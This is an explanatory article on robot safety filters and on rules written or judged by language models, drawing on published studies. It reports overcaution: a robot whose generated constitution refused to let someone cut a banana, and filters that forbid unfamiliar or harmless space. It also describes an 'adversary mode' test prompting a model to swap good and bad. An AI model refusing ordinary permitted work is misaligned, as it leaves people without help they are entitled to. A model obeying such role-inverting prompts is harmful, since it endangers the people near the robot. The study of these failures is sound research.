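A safety filter enforces a limit while the robot is moving. If a command from the planner is safe, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, it substitutes the closest safe command.

A common design uses a control barrier function, a formula B that is positive in safe positions, zero at the edge and negative beyond it. For a knife that must stay 30 centimetres from the guest, B could be the distance to the guest minus 30 centimetres. The filter allows only commands for which

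rate of change of B ≥ −αB

where α is a number that the engineer chooses. Let α be 2 per second. When the knife is 50 centimetres from the guest, B is 20, so the knife may approach at up to 40 centimetres per second. At 35 centimetres, the maximum is 10 centimetres per second, and at 30 the knife may not come any closer. If the planner asks for 60 centimetres per second at the first of these distances, the filter reduces it to 40.

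Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, restate the theorem behind these filters. The theorem guarantees that a robot that starts in the safe region stays there forever if the equations for its motion are right and every position in the region has a command that satisfies the inequality and that the motors can deliver. The safe region must also exclude everything dangerous, which the theorem can't establish.

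This guarantee can fail when the guest moves. If the guest leans in at one metre per second when the knife is 35 centimetres away, the arm has to back away at 90 centimetres per second to satisfy the inequality. If it can't, no permitted command exists and the guarantee no longer applies. The filter also relies on the cameras to measure the distance, and the theorem assumes continuous control, whereas a real controller sends commands at intervals.

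Yang and Sibai also tried to learn the filter itself. Their program infers a limit from demonstrations, uses it to label simulated situations as safe or unsafe, and trains a neural network on the labels to act as B. They note that such networks are easier to design but lack a guarantee of correctness. Yang and Sibai compared their network with one trained on the true labels.

| Simulated system | Collisions, learned labels | Goal reached, learned labels | Collisions, true labels | Goal reached, true labels |
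|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot avoiding a circle | 0% | 80.6% | 0% | 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| Car | 1.8% | 97.6% | 0.3% | 99.6% |
| Quadrotor | 17.1% | 77.2% | 1.5% | 98.0% |

The quadrotor hit the ground in about one flight in six. A slower version of the training reduced this to 9.3%. By contrast, an older method, ROCBF, had no collisions on the simplest task, but it reached the goal only 9.8% of the time because it treated so much safe space as forbidden.

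Yang and Sibai's program also marked areas far from the obstacle as forbidden, just because no demonstration went there. Chou and colleagues made the opposite choice and listed only the cells that must be forbidden. A kitchen robot that forbids everything unfamiliar might refuse to cross an empty part of the table that the owner never used, while one that allows everything it can't prove forbidden might carry the pan over the laptop.

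### Limits that people should write

Limits that protect people from the arm itself do not require any of this inference. The main example is ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots. Its 2025 edition incorporated material on robots that share a workspace with people, which had been in a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, since 2016.

One of its approaches is to keep enough distance for the robot to stop before anyone reaches it. Suppose a person walks towards the robot at the usual assumed speed of 1.6 metres per second, while the arm moves towards the person at 0.5 metres per second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.4 to stop. In that half-second, the person covers 80 centimetres and the arm 15. With a margin of 20 centimetres for measurement errors, the robot must start reacting when the person is 1.15 metres away.

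An engineer can calculate this number before the robot has moved, and an inspector can check it with a stopwatch and a tape measure. Users' corrections would be poor evidence for it because nobody can see a robot's braking distance by watching it work. Someone who has stood too close a hundred times without injury may conclude that standing there is safe.

Another approach lets the robot touch people but limits the force. The 2016 specification gives separate limits for different parts of the body, including about 150 newtons for steady force on an arm and twice that for a brief impact. Such a limit would have ruled out the simulated itch-scratching robot that pressed on a patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons. It wouldn't make a knife safe, since a sharp edge can cut with far less force.

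European law also relies on written limits for machines that learn. The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It requires control systems with self-evolving behaviour to keep a machine within its defined task and movement space, so someone has to define those limits regardless of what the machine learns.

### Written limits outside, learned preferences inside

These rules suggest a layered design in which the planner discards every trajectory that breaks a written limit and ranks the rest by the learned score. A filter then enforces the same limits during the motion, in case the arm drifts or somebody moves. The meal-assistance robot of Silver and colleagues has a similar division.

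The main advantage of written limits is that bad feedback can't cancel them. A cook who keeps correcting the robot towards shorter routes can change how it handles the eggs, but not how close it brings a knife to the guest. The learned part can also be wrong without putting anyone in danger, as long as the written limits cover every way the robot could hurt somebody.

Neither layer guarantees that the robot will follow the rule about heavy and fragile things. The written limits concern harm to people, so carrying a pan above a carton of eggs violates none of them. The learned score penalises that route, but the robot may still take it to avoid a long detour, as it did when the detour was 70 centimetres. The written limits can make this more likely, because closing routes to protect the guest may leave only longer detours around the eggs.

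Moving the whole rule to the outer layer would require the function `expected_damage`, which nobody knows how to write, but parts of the rule can move. For example, a robot that can recognise one particular vase can follow "Never carry anything over this vase" without a definition of "fragile". The owner could state this rule in words, and a language model could turn it into a limit.

For preferences that can be traded away, an engineer could write a rule for when the robot should ask its owner. If the best-scoring route still takes a heavy load over a fragile object, the robot stops and shows the owner the alternatives. The owner decides whether the detour is worth it after seeing the objects and distance involved. An owner who is asked about every teacup will soon turn the questions off, so the engineer would need to set a threshold for asking. The rule also relies on the same object labels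 as the score, so a robot that mistakes a wine glass for a plastic cup won't ask before carrying a heavy pan over it.

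## Rules written or judged by language models

A language model can propose a rule about a danger that nobody in the household has noticed, because the text and images in its training data associate eggs with breaking and water with ruined laptops. The *iPack* packing robot relied on such knowledge for its list of groceries not to stack.

A rule written by a language model is partly written and partly learned. Anyone can read, edit or delete it, like an engineer's rule, but it comes from a neural network fitted to what people write in general rather than to corrections from the household. An engineer should therefore both read it and test it on new objects. Once somebody in the household has read and approved a rule, it is reasonable to treat it as theirs. This does not apply if the robot queries the model again in every scene and acts on the answer, because nobody has approved that answer.

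### Turning object names into forbidden space

Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, used a language model to supply the limits for a safety filter. Their main example is a robot that may carry a dry sponge above a laptop but not a cup of water. The system works in four steps:

1. A depth camera takes 50 to 200 pictures of the scene, and a program combines them into a three-dimensional map in which each object has a shape and a name.
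2. The program gives the names of the load and one other object to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, and asks whether a particular arrangement is unsafe, such as the load being above the object. It covers 12 arrangements, repeats each question and takes the majority answer. It also asks whether the robot should be cautious near the object and whether it may rotate the load.
3. Each "unsafe" answer becomes a forbidden region. For "above", the program copies the object's shape, places the copy overhead beyond the robot's reach and fits a smooth solid around both, which makes a column.
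4. A safety filter keeps the gripper out of these regions, checking the robot's commands 45 times a second.

In its simplest form, the solid is an ellipsoid, and the filter uses the formula

h = (x/a)² + (y/b)² + (z/c)² − 1

where x, y and z give the gripper's position relative to the centre of the solid, and a, b and c are half the solid's width, depth and height. The value of h is zero on the surface and positive outside. Other exponents make the shape boxier.

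In one demonstration, h could fall at a rate of at most h² per second, or a quarter of that when the robot had to be cautious. If a solid is 40 centimetres wide and the gripper is approaching from the side, 10 centimetres from the edge, h is 1.25 and the gripper may move at about 10 centimetres per second, or 2.6 with caution.

Brunke and colleagues tested the semantic filter on a real arm that a person steered remotely, with five trajectories for each of eight combinations of scene and load. When the arm carried a cup of water near a laptop and books, it broke at least one constraint 59% of the time without a filter and 42% of the time with a filter that accounted only for shapes. With the semantic filter, it broke none in any scene. The filter also didn't slow people down in a separate study of moving a bottle, where they completed 132 transfers an hour with it and 120 without.

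However, the count of zero covers only violations of constraints that the system itself had generated. If GPT-4o had overlooked a danger, the count would not have included it.

The researchers also tested the rules against more than 50 constraints they had specified as correct, which gives a better measure of the rules' quality. When asked for all the constraints in a scene at once, GPT-4o found 78% of the correct ones, but only 29% of the constraints it listed were correct. Asking about one pair at a time raised these figures to 99% and 60%. At those rates, GPT-4o would list about 66 unnecessary constraints for a scene with 100 real ones. Brunke and colleagues adjusted the prompt until it reached the accuracy they wanted on their validation data, so the error rate may be higher for new objects.

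Unnecessary constraints are the safer kind of mistake, but they matter more here because the filter treats forbidden regions as hard limits. If GPT-4o labels "pan above eggs" as unsafe, the robot cannot carry the pan over the carton at any height, however long the detour.

Brunke and colleagues, not the language model, decided how strictly the filter enforced each rule. They made the regions hard limits but turned the rule against tilting a cup into a weighted penalty, because a hard limit on tilt would more often have left the filter with no permitted command.

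Later filters take their constraints from other sources. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) describes a navigation system that translates free-form instructions into constraints, and another system, *AnySafe*, that adapts to a picture of what the user wants to avoid.

### Constitutions generated from pictures

A robot can also use a language model to decide whether to accept an instruction. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) tested whether written rules improve that decision. They put a set of rules, which they call a constitution, in the model's prompt before each question.

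One method of generating rules and test questions together started with ordinary images of homes and offices. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro suggested a change that would make each scene dangerous, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator made the change. Gemini then wrote good and bad instructions for the new scene, along with rules against the bad ones. For a tabletop with an added chainsaw, it wrote the rule "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

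The resulting benchmark, ASIMOV, also includes questions based on injury reports from about 100 US hospitals and dilemmas from science fiction. People labelled 1,140 of the validation instructions as desirable or undesirable. A model's alignment rate is how often its answer matches those labels.

A program assembles a constitution by going through the generated rules and adding only those that the constitution doesn't already cover and that cause no ethical conflict. A language model can then amend the rules by inventing a situation in which a rule gives the wrong result, rewriting the rule to handle it and repeating the process. For example, a ban on injuring people would stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so the amended rule requires the robot to minimise harm.

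Sermanet and colleagues compared these constitutions with short ones that people had written, including Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which tell a robot not to harm people, to obey them and to protect itself. They tested each constitution in a normal mode and an adversary mode. In adversary mode, the prompt told the model to swap good and bad but still follow its constitution. These are some of the results with Gemini 1.5 Pro:

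| Constitution | Normal mode | Adversary mode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Three Laws, amended ten times | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 32 generated rules | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| 32 generated rules, amended five times | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The rise from 68.7% to 80.6% after amendment is an average over both modes. In normal mode, which is closer to everyday use, the 32 generated rules scored lower than no constitution before amendment and 3.1 points higher after it. The comparison is slightly unfair to the model without rules, which had to judge whether an instruction was undesirable, a vaguer question than whether it violated the constitution.

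Asimov's laws averaged 75.1%. The merged sets of 32, 64 and 128 rules generated from images all had lower averages until amendment improved them. Amending the Three Laws, however, lowered their average.

The longest constitution in the table is about 300,000 characters long, or roughly 50,000 words. Its main advantage was in adversary mode. In normal mode, it scored slightly below a two-line constitution of 388 characters called "Theory of Mind: Most Humans", which reached 88.3% after one amendment. Long rules therefore seem to help most when something has corrupted the model's judgement.

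The effect also depended on the model. On the injury questions alone, the Three Laws lowered Gemini's score from 89.7% to 87.6% but raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo from 90.6% to 92.0%. Both models are several generations old, so these scores are a poor guide to how well current models judge safety.

ASIMOV tests judgements about instructions, not motions. A constitution might stop a robot from obeying "put the pan on the eggs". But "move the pan to the right end of the table" is harmless as an instruction, and any danger depends on the route the planner chooses.

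### Models as judges of what the robot is doing

Judging a motion requires looking at the robot while it works. Tabbara and colleagues designed one filter to follow any constraint a user types, such as "avoid the wine bottle". The filter is latent, meaning it works on a neural network's internal summary of the camera images and the text.

The filter estimates a value V for each situation s:

V(s) = min{h(s), max V(next situation)}

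Here h is positive when the robot obeys the constraint and negative when it violates it. The maximum is over the robot's possible actions, so V measures how bad the worst moment from now on will be if the robot acts as safely as it can. If V is negative, the robot can no longer avoid a violation.

Training such a filter requires a source for h. For simple obstacles, an engineer can use distance. Tabbara and colleagues point out that other failures, such as placing a heavy item on a fragile surface, can't naturally be expressed as a distance. They therefore tested whether vision-language models, which take images as well as text, could judge such failures.

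Eleven models looked at simulated scenes in which a robot had to avoid disturbing named objects. In one test, the model saw a single moment and had to say whether the robot had broken the constraint. In another, it saw two moments and had to pick the safer one. These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | Violations detected | Safe images recognised | Correct on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
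| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 56.4% | 95.2% | 57.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.8% | 91.2% | 65.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 55.2% | 77.6% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33.2% | 94.8% | 52.6% |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 85.6% | 35.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% |

Guessing would get half the pairs right. Even Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a model made for robots, missed more than 40% of violations. Ten-frame sequences didn't help. The best model detected only 37.6% of the sequences that contained a violation.

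The correct answers came from the simulator's records of contact and toppling, and the researchers set the order for the other pairs. When neither image showed a violation, the one with the larger gap between gripper and object counted as safer. When both did, touching an object counted as less serious than knocking it over. The figures therefore don't show how well the models agree with people. Nobody measured how well people would do on the same images, and a light touch may be hard for anyone to see.

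Knowing which of two moments is safer also doesn't show whether either is acceptable, so the answers don't determine the safety limit, where h should be zero. Human comparisons have the same limitation.

Because the judges were unreliable, Tabbara and colleagues instead trained the filter on distances provided by the simulator. When a simulated arm had to move a block past obstacles, the camera-based filter reduced the share of attempts with a collision from 76% to 46%, but the success rate fell from 100% to 40%. In a wiping task, the share of attempts with a collision fell from 84% to 72%, and the share of dirt wiped fell from 62% to 6%.

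The filter responded to the words in the constraint. In one test of the block task, the arm touched the object named in the constraint in 26% of attempts and an unnamed one in 74%. When the objects were new to the filter, the arm touched the named object in 52% of attempts. The filter does not guarantee safety, and the tests covered only constraints about avoiding objects or grasping the right block, not the rule about heavy and fragile things.

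### Rules in the user's own words

A spoken correction, unlike a push on the arm, can explain what is wrong. A person who says "Not over the eggs, the pan is too heavy" is telling the robot that the problem is the pan's weight, not its heat. In *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, Santos, Li and colleagues (2024) built a wheeled robot that accepts simpler commands, such as "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape".

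A vision-language model finds the object the user named in the camera image and draws a box around it. The program projects the box onto the floor, adds the area to the robot's forbidden region and updates the safety filter. In two simulated homes and on a real robot, this was the only method tested that both avoided the physical obstacles and followed the user's request. On the real robot, the trip took 26 seconds, compared with 18 for a planner that drove through the taped-off area.

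In one simulated test, the update took about three seconds. The robot could still avoid the area completely when the command came after six or nine seconds, but not after twelve. A pan moving at 20 centimetres per second would travel 60 centimetres during a three-second update, so a shout would come too late if the pan were already beside the eggs.

The method also only adds forbidden places, so it would turn "don't carry the pan over the eggs" into a ban on carrying anything over the eggs, even a bread roll. To allow the roll, the rule has to refer to the load as well as the place, as Brunke and colleagues' questions do.

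*Text2Interaction* (Thumm, Agia and colleagues, 2024) lets a user give one instruction about both the task and how to do it, such as handing over a screwdriver so that it is comfortable to grab. A language model picks the sequence of actions and writes a short Python function that estimates how likely each action is to satisfy the user. The model also chooses settings for a safety controller, but only from presets that engineers wrote to follow the industrial safety standards.

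The planner multiplies F by Q, the estimated chance that the robot can carry out the action. Suppose one route has a 95% chance of working and a 10% chance of pleasing the user, while another has a 50% chance of each. Adding the chances would rank the first route higher (1.05 to 1.00), but multiplying them ranks the second higher (0.25 to 0.095).

Thumm and colleagues present this as a way to avoid balancing weights by hand, but the trade-off remains because the logarithm of the product is a sum with equal weights. The generated code now influences the trade-off through how sharply F falls when the robot does something the user dislikes.

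Eighteen people worked with the real robot. 83% of them agreed that it took their preferences into account, and 94% preferred it to an earlier planner. That planner handled preferences about which actions to take but not about how to move, so the comparison shows that people value the extra control. It doesn't show whether the generated functions were better than ones a programmer would write or an algorithm would learn from the same users.

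Hong, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs*, let the language model request only actions from a fixed list, such as picking up a named object, with values inside limits that engineers set. A program rejects requests that refer to an object missing from the scene, and a planner checks the whole motion before the arm moves.

On the hardest task, this system succeeded in 60% of attempts and a fixed script in 10%, but the script did slightly better on the easiest task. The design prevents many malformed commands, but the final checks cover only reach, collisions and preset motion limits. A pan above a carton of eggs would pass these checks unless somebody added a rule against it.

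### Wording, perception and physical knowledge

One objection to all these systems is that a small change in wording can produce a different rule. In Santos and colleagues' simulated gym, the description "floormat and weights" produced a forbidden area 0.83 times the true size, while "exercise station" produced one 4.04 times the true size. But four descriptions of a rug in a hallway all produced roughly the right area.

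Repeating a question and taking the majority answer, as Brunke and colleagues did, reduces random variation but doesn't correct an error that the question's wording causes every time. A robot could show the user the forbidden area before adopting it, then store the approved rule so that it doesn't change from day to day.

A sensible rule can also fail because the robot has misidentified an object. Tabbara and colleagues asked their models which object the gripper was holding. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 was right 74% of the time, and GPT-5.5 was right 46% of the time. Brunke and colleagues' system gives each object the closest name on a fixed list, so an object missing from the list gets the wrong name, and GPT-4o may then give an answer that is correct for the named object rather than the real one.

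Hand-written rules and learned scores depend on the same labels as language models, so labeling errors are not a reason to go back to those methods. A household should not take a robot's fluent explanation as evidence that it perceived the scene correctly. The clarifying questions in Hong and colleagues' system help when an instruction could refer to either of two cups, but not when the robot is confident in a wrong label.

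Physical quantities are harder to infer from words. A language model can associate cast iron with weight, but it can't tell from the name "box" whether a particular box holds nails or cereal. Brunke and colleagues' yes-or-no answers also leave out how far the load could fall and how soft it is. None of the tests described here required a model to estimate a weight or an impact force, so they don't show how well it could.

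The arm can weigh the box itself, so the language model would only have to guess what such a box usually contains and how those contents tend to break. That guess is unreliable when the box holds something unusual.

### Rules that nobody in the household chose

A generated rule can be sound for most people but wrong for the robot's owner. In a live demonstration, Sermanet and colleagues' system refused to let someone cut a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. It also objected to cutting an egg because it classed the egg as a living thing. The researchers consider the refusal over the banana a failure of common sense, but the objection over the egg a moral judgement on which people disagree.

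They don't propose one constitution for everyone, and they advise people to review and edit the rules before using them. People can realistically do that for 32 short rules but not for 50,000 words. A robot could instead show its owner a rule the first time that rule changes a motion, as in "I am taking the long way round because the pan could break the eggs". The owner could then accept the rule or add an exception. A visitor who never sees the message would still depend on the written limits that protect everyone.

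### What is left to specify

Of the five difficulties in writing a preference down, language models help most with cases that nobody thought of. A model can supply a rule about lit candles that an engineer forgot to write, provided that the robot recognises the candle. Models also reduce the labour of writing exceptions. Nobody has to label a million ordered pairs of household objects in advance if the robot can query a model about each pair when it comes up. But to apply an exception for eggs in a rigid case, the robot must still detect the case.

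For words without an agreed measurement, such as "fragile", a model can follow ordinary usage without a numerical threshold. But when the model applies the word too widely, as with the banana, the engineer has no number to adjust. People's preferences also still differ, although someone who can describe an unusual preference no longer needs to program it.

Language models help least when a preference competes with other aims. Brunke and colleagues' filter bans the route over the eggs, and a constitution may discourage it, but neither specifies how long a detour is worth taking. An engineer could ask a language model for the preference's weight, but a reply of −0.3 would not measure this owner's patience. The owner's choices between actual routes are better evidence. A robot could therefore use a language model to recognize that the pan could damage the eggs, and then ask the owner to compare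 the short route with the detour.
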